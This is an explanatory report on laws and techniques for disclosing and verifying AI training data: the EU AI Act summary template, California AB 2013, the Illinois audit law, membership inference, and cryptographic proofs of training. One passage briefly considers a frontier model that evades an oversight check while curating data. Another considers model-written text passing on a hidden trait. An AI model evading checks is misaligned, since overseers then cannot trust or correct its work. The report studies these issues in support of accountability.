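The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The developer in the example could truthfully fill it in as follows.

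| Field | A truthful answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | How much of the pool the agent discarded |
| Types of content and languages | General web text, mostly English | The near absence of forum posts |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with a link | Which pages the agent chose |
| General approach to selecting parts of a dataset | An automated system chose pages for quality | The rule, the score it maximised and the 399 rejected rules |
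| Domains crawled | None, because the developer ran no crawler | Every website in the corpus |
| Synthetic data | Arguably none, if the rewriting counts as cleaning | The rewriting model and its prompt |
| Removal of illegal content | A general description of the filters | Any selection meant to improve the model |

Only the fourth row covers how the developer selected data, and one sentence would probably be enough to fill it in. The size bands are so wide that a corpus ten times larger or a hundred times smaller would fall into the same band.

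The list of domains is the most useful part of the form for publishers, but it covers only text that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. The developer must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on it has to give only the dataset's name and a link. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

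The template's section on synthetic data covers training on another model's output, but excludes the use of models to "clean or enrich data". The exclusion presumably covers DataEvolve's deletion of menus and page numbers, but not turning a page into questions and answers. The template has no test for cases in between. Mi and colleagues measured their cleaned documents and found them close to Wikipedia-style rewrites, so two developers with very similar text could give opposite answers. A developer that answers yes must identify the models it used, but does not have to disclose the instructions it gave them.

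The Commission left these gaps on purpose. Its notice says that the template protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", and that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. The template is mainly meant to help people exercise legal rights, such as copyright, and was not meant for auditing a selection procedure.

### What the AI Office can demand

Regulators can request confidential technical documentation, which Annex XI of the AI Act requires to cover how the developer obtained and selected its data, including curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. The developer in the example would have to describe its agent there, although the Annex does not specify how much detail to give. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from this requirement but must still provide the public summary.

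The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request documentation, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Fines for a faulty summary can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

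Article 91 of the Act allows the Office to request any additional information it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). If that information is insufficient, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts and seek access to the model, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). Draft procedural rules would also let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

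Article 92 grants access to the model but not to its corpus. The Office would probably have to request the agent's logs under Article 91, arguing that it needed them to check what the developer had written about data selection. That argument seems reasonable but is untested.

So far the Office has had more basic problems to deal with. When it sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary at all. Sources disagree on the exact date. Mätzler, a lawyer writing in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Even when a summary exists, the Office does not plan to check work by work whether a model trained on particular content.

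### California's disclosures and the Illinois audit

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released in 2022 or later that the public can use. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists twelve items that a developer must post on its website, such as the sources or owners of its datasets, the approximate number of data points and whether the data includes personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own.

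Two of the items concern curation. A developer must disclose whether it cleaned, processed or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. An earlier draft would have required "a description" of this work, as a California Assembly analysis shows, but under the final law the developer in the example could simply answer, "Yes, to improve quality."

California law requires a developer to disclose whether it used synthetic data generation, defined as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rewriting a web page arguably fits that definition. The same developer could therefore truthfully report synthetic data in its California disclosure and none in its EU disclosure.

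Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring an independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on its findings. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit and later publish a redacted report. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

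Training the model in the example takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ operations

which is about 1/500 of the threshold. Suppose instead that the corpus were one part of a much larger run by a company that the law covers. The audit would still check only the company's plan for catastrophic risks, and the requirements it tests never mention training data. If the plan named the removal of weapons research as a safeguard, the auditor could ask for evidence that the filter had worked. Missing forum posts would be outside the audit's scope.

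The plan must cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own frontier models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This requirement might apply to a frontier model that evaded a check while curating data, but only if the evasion could contribute to a disaster on the scale the law defines, such as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### What companies disclose

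Legal duties matter because voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores major developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be because the index added new companies and new questions about data. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a company can disclose far more than most do. A high score does not mean that an outsider has verified what the company disclosed.

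### Testing whether a model saw a text

An outsider who can query a model might try to bypass the developer's account with membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, since a model tends to predict text better after training on it. A stronger version, the likelihood-ratio attack, also trains reference models with and without the text, and computes

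Λ(x) = p( loss on x | trained with x ) / p( loss on x | trained without x )

Suppose reference models have an average loss of 2.47 on a page if they trained on it and 2.50 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The developer's model has a loss of 2.46. That loss is about 1.35 times as likely for a model that trained on the page as for one that did not, which is very weak evidence. If the agent kept 2.6% of its pool, as Weco AI's did, the test raises the probability that this page was in the corpus from 2.6% to 3.5%.

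Pretraining leaves only small differences between how well a model predicts pages it trained on and pages it didn't, because it may see each page only once among hundreds of millions. Many pages outside the corpus also share passages with pages inside it, which blurs the line between the two groups. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks that try to detect whether a model trained on a given text. On models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Some earlier successes had compared texts from different periods, so those attacks were probably detecting a text's date rather than whether the model had trained on it.

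In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger attacks could better identify a model's training texts. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack on models with up to one billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens from C4. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Many verdicts on individual texts depended so heavily on randomness in training that they were no better than a coin flip.

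An outsider would struggle to do even that well, because good reference models require a similar corpus and training recipe. Rewriting hampers this test, as it does text matching, because the publisher has only its original page and not the version used in training. If an agent favours predictable text, the pages it selects will have lower loss than the pages it rejects, even in a model that trained on neither, so a simple test will wrongly indicate that the model trained on the selected pages.

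Testing a whole collection is more promising than testing a single document, since many weak signals can add up. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) combined several membership tests and separated the parts of the Pile used in training from the unused parts without a false positive. The method needs comparable text that the model cannot have seen, such as a publisher's unpublished drafts.

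Curation weakens this approach too. In the example, training on a page shifts the model's loss on that page by 0.6 standard deviations. If the developer used all of a publisher's pages, the gap between 100 published pages and 100 drafts would be about 4.2 standard errors. If the agent kept only 2.6% of the pages, the average shift would be 0.016 standard deviations. A gap of two standard errors would then require about 33,000 pages in each group, and few publishers have that many unpublished drafts.

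### Proving what a model trained on

To prove its account to outsiders, a developer can first commit to a corpus by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single character of the corpus. Suppose the 500-billion-token corpus contains 500 million documents. The developer can hash each document, then hash the results in pairs until one 32-byte string remains. To prove later that a document belongs to the corpus, it needs to reveal only that document and 29 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

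The hash shows that the list has not changed since publication. It doesn't show that the model trained on that list. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer also commit to the training code, random seed, order of the data and saved checkpoints. A verifier can then retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and see whether the result is close enough. (It will rarely be identical, because large processors do not always add numbers in the same order.)

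Retraining 5 of 100 such segments takes about 5% of the original run's compute, but if the developer lied about one segment, the verifier has only a 5% chance of choosing it. Choi and colleagues therefore add a check for every segment that takes much less compute. A model predicts text better for a short time after training on it, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the documents that the developer claims it was just trained on. They tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and it caught a wide range of attempts to cheat. A small amount of hidden data could still go undetected. The verifier also needs to see the training data, so the check suits trusted auditors rather than the public.

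Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust, because they can show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. They remain far too slow for language models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with ten million parameters and a batch of 16 images, although checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. Training on the 500-billion-token corpus in batches of four million tokens would take 125,000 steps. Proving those steps at 15 minutes each would take more than three and a half years, even for a model 7,000 times smaller than the one in the example.

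Even a perfect proof would show only that the model trained on the committed corpus. To check the curation, an auditor would also need commitments to the candidate pool and to the code, seed and prompt named in the manifest. The auditor could then rerun the selection. Rewriting is harder to repeat exactly, but the auditor could have the same model rewrite a few thousand pages and check whether the results differ only slightly from the versions in the corpus.

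### What each level of access could establish

The table covers the example at three levels of access. Query access here includes the probabilities the model assigns to text, which many commercial services do not provide.

| Question | Published summary | Query access | On-site access to logs and manifests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an agent choose the text? | Only if the developer volunteers it | No | Yes, from the code and logs |
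| Did it remove forum posts? | No | Perhaps, if the model predicts informal text unusually badly | Yes, by comparing the pool with the corpus |
| Did the rewriting soften medical claims? | No | The model's answers may suggest it, but later training could also be the cause | Yes, by comparing originals with rewrites |
| Did the corpus contain test questions? | No | Sometimes, if the model can recite them | Yes for exact copies, less reliably for reworded ones |
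| How many rules did the agent try? | No | No | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Did model-written text pass on a hidden trait? | No | Only if someone tests for that trait | Only with further training experiments |

An auditor working on site can easily find large changes between the pool and the corpus. If forum posts made up 5% of the pool and 0.1% of the corpus, samples of 2,000 documents from each would contain about 100 forum posts from the pool and 2 from the corpus. The auditor could do this check in a few days without training a model. Finding fourteen bad documents among millions would be as hard for the auditor as it is for the developer.

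The auditor also depends on records that the developer wrote. The auditor can check a random sample to see whether the manifest matches the stored corpus, but a missing log is harder to detect. If the developer sent a hash of the agent's log to an outside party each day during the work, it could not later delete a failed attempt from the log without being detected. The developer could still run experiments on a machine that keeps no log, so the auditor would also want to compare the log with records of computing use.

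None of the three laws clearly gives anyone this kind of access to a curating system. The Illinois law comes closest in method because it lets auditors read unredacted material on the developer's premises, but their task is to assess catastrophic risk. The EU's powers cover more subjects, but nobody has yet used them to examine how a developer selected its data.

### Trade secrets, privacy and copyright

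Developers object most often that disclosure destroys trade secrets. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains, he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that appeal judges also seemed sceptical in November. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

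Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label because it doesn't require developers to disclose source code or model weights. The comparison works well for a general summary, but less well for a selection rule or a cleaning prompt, which a competitor could copy in an afternoon. On-site review suits rules and prompts better, and the Illinois law already lets developers forbid auditors from copying or removing material.

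Confidential review can miss problems that outside researchers might find. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that the public knows about child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset only because outside researchers could examine the dataset. An auditor hired to check something else might not have looked for it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for public disclosure on the related ground that large technology companies currently control what anyone can learn about how their systems work.

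Privacy is a stronger reason to keep a full manifest confidential. A list of web addresses could lead readers to personal pages that their owners have since deleted. Publishing hashes instead only partly solves this, because anyone who already has a copy of a page can hash it and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each document before hashing it, and can reveal the string to an auditor when necessary.

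Developers also fear that a detailed list would help copyright holders sue them. It probably would, and the European Commission says one purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. A company that expects its manifest to be used as evidence against it has a reason to keep the manifest vague, or to prefer rewritten text whose sources are harder to recognise. A legal duty to keep the manifest, with access limited to regulators and auditors unless a court orders otherwise, would remove the reason to keep it vague, but the company would still have a reason to prefer rewritten text.
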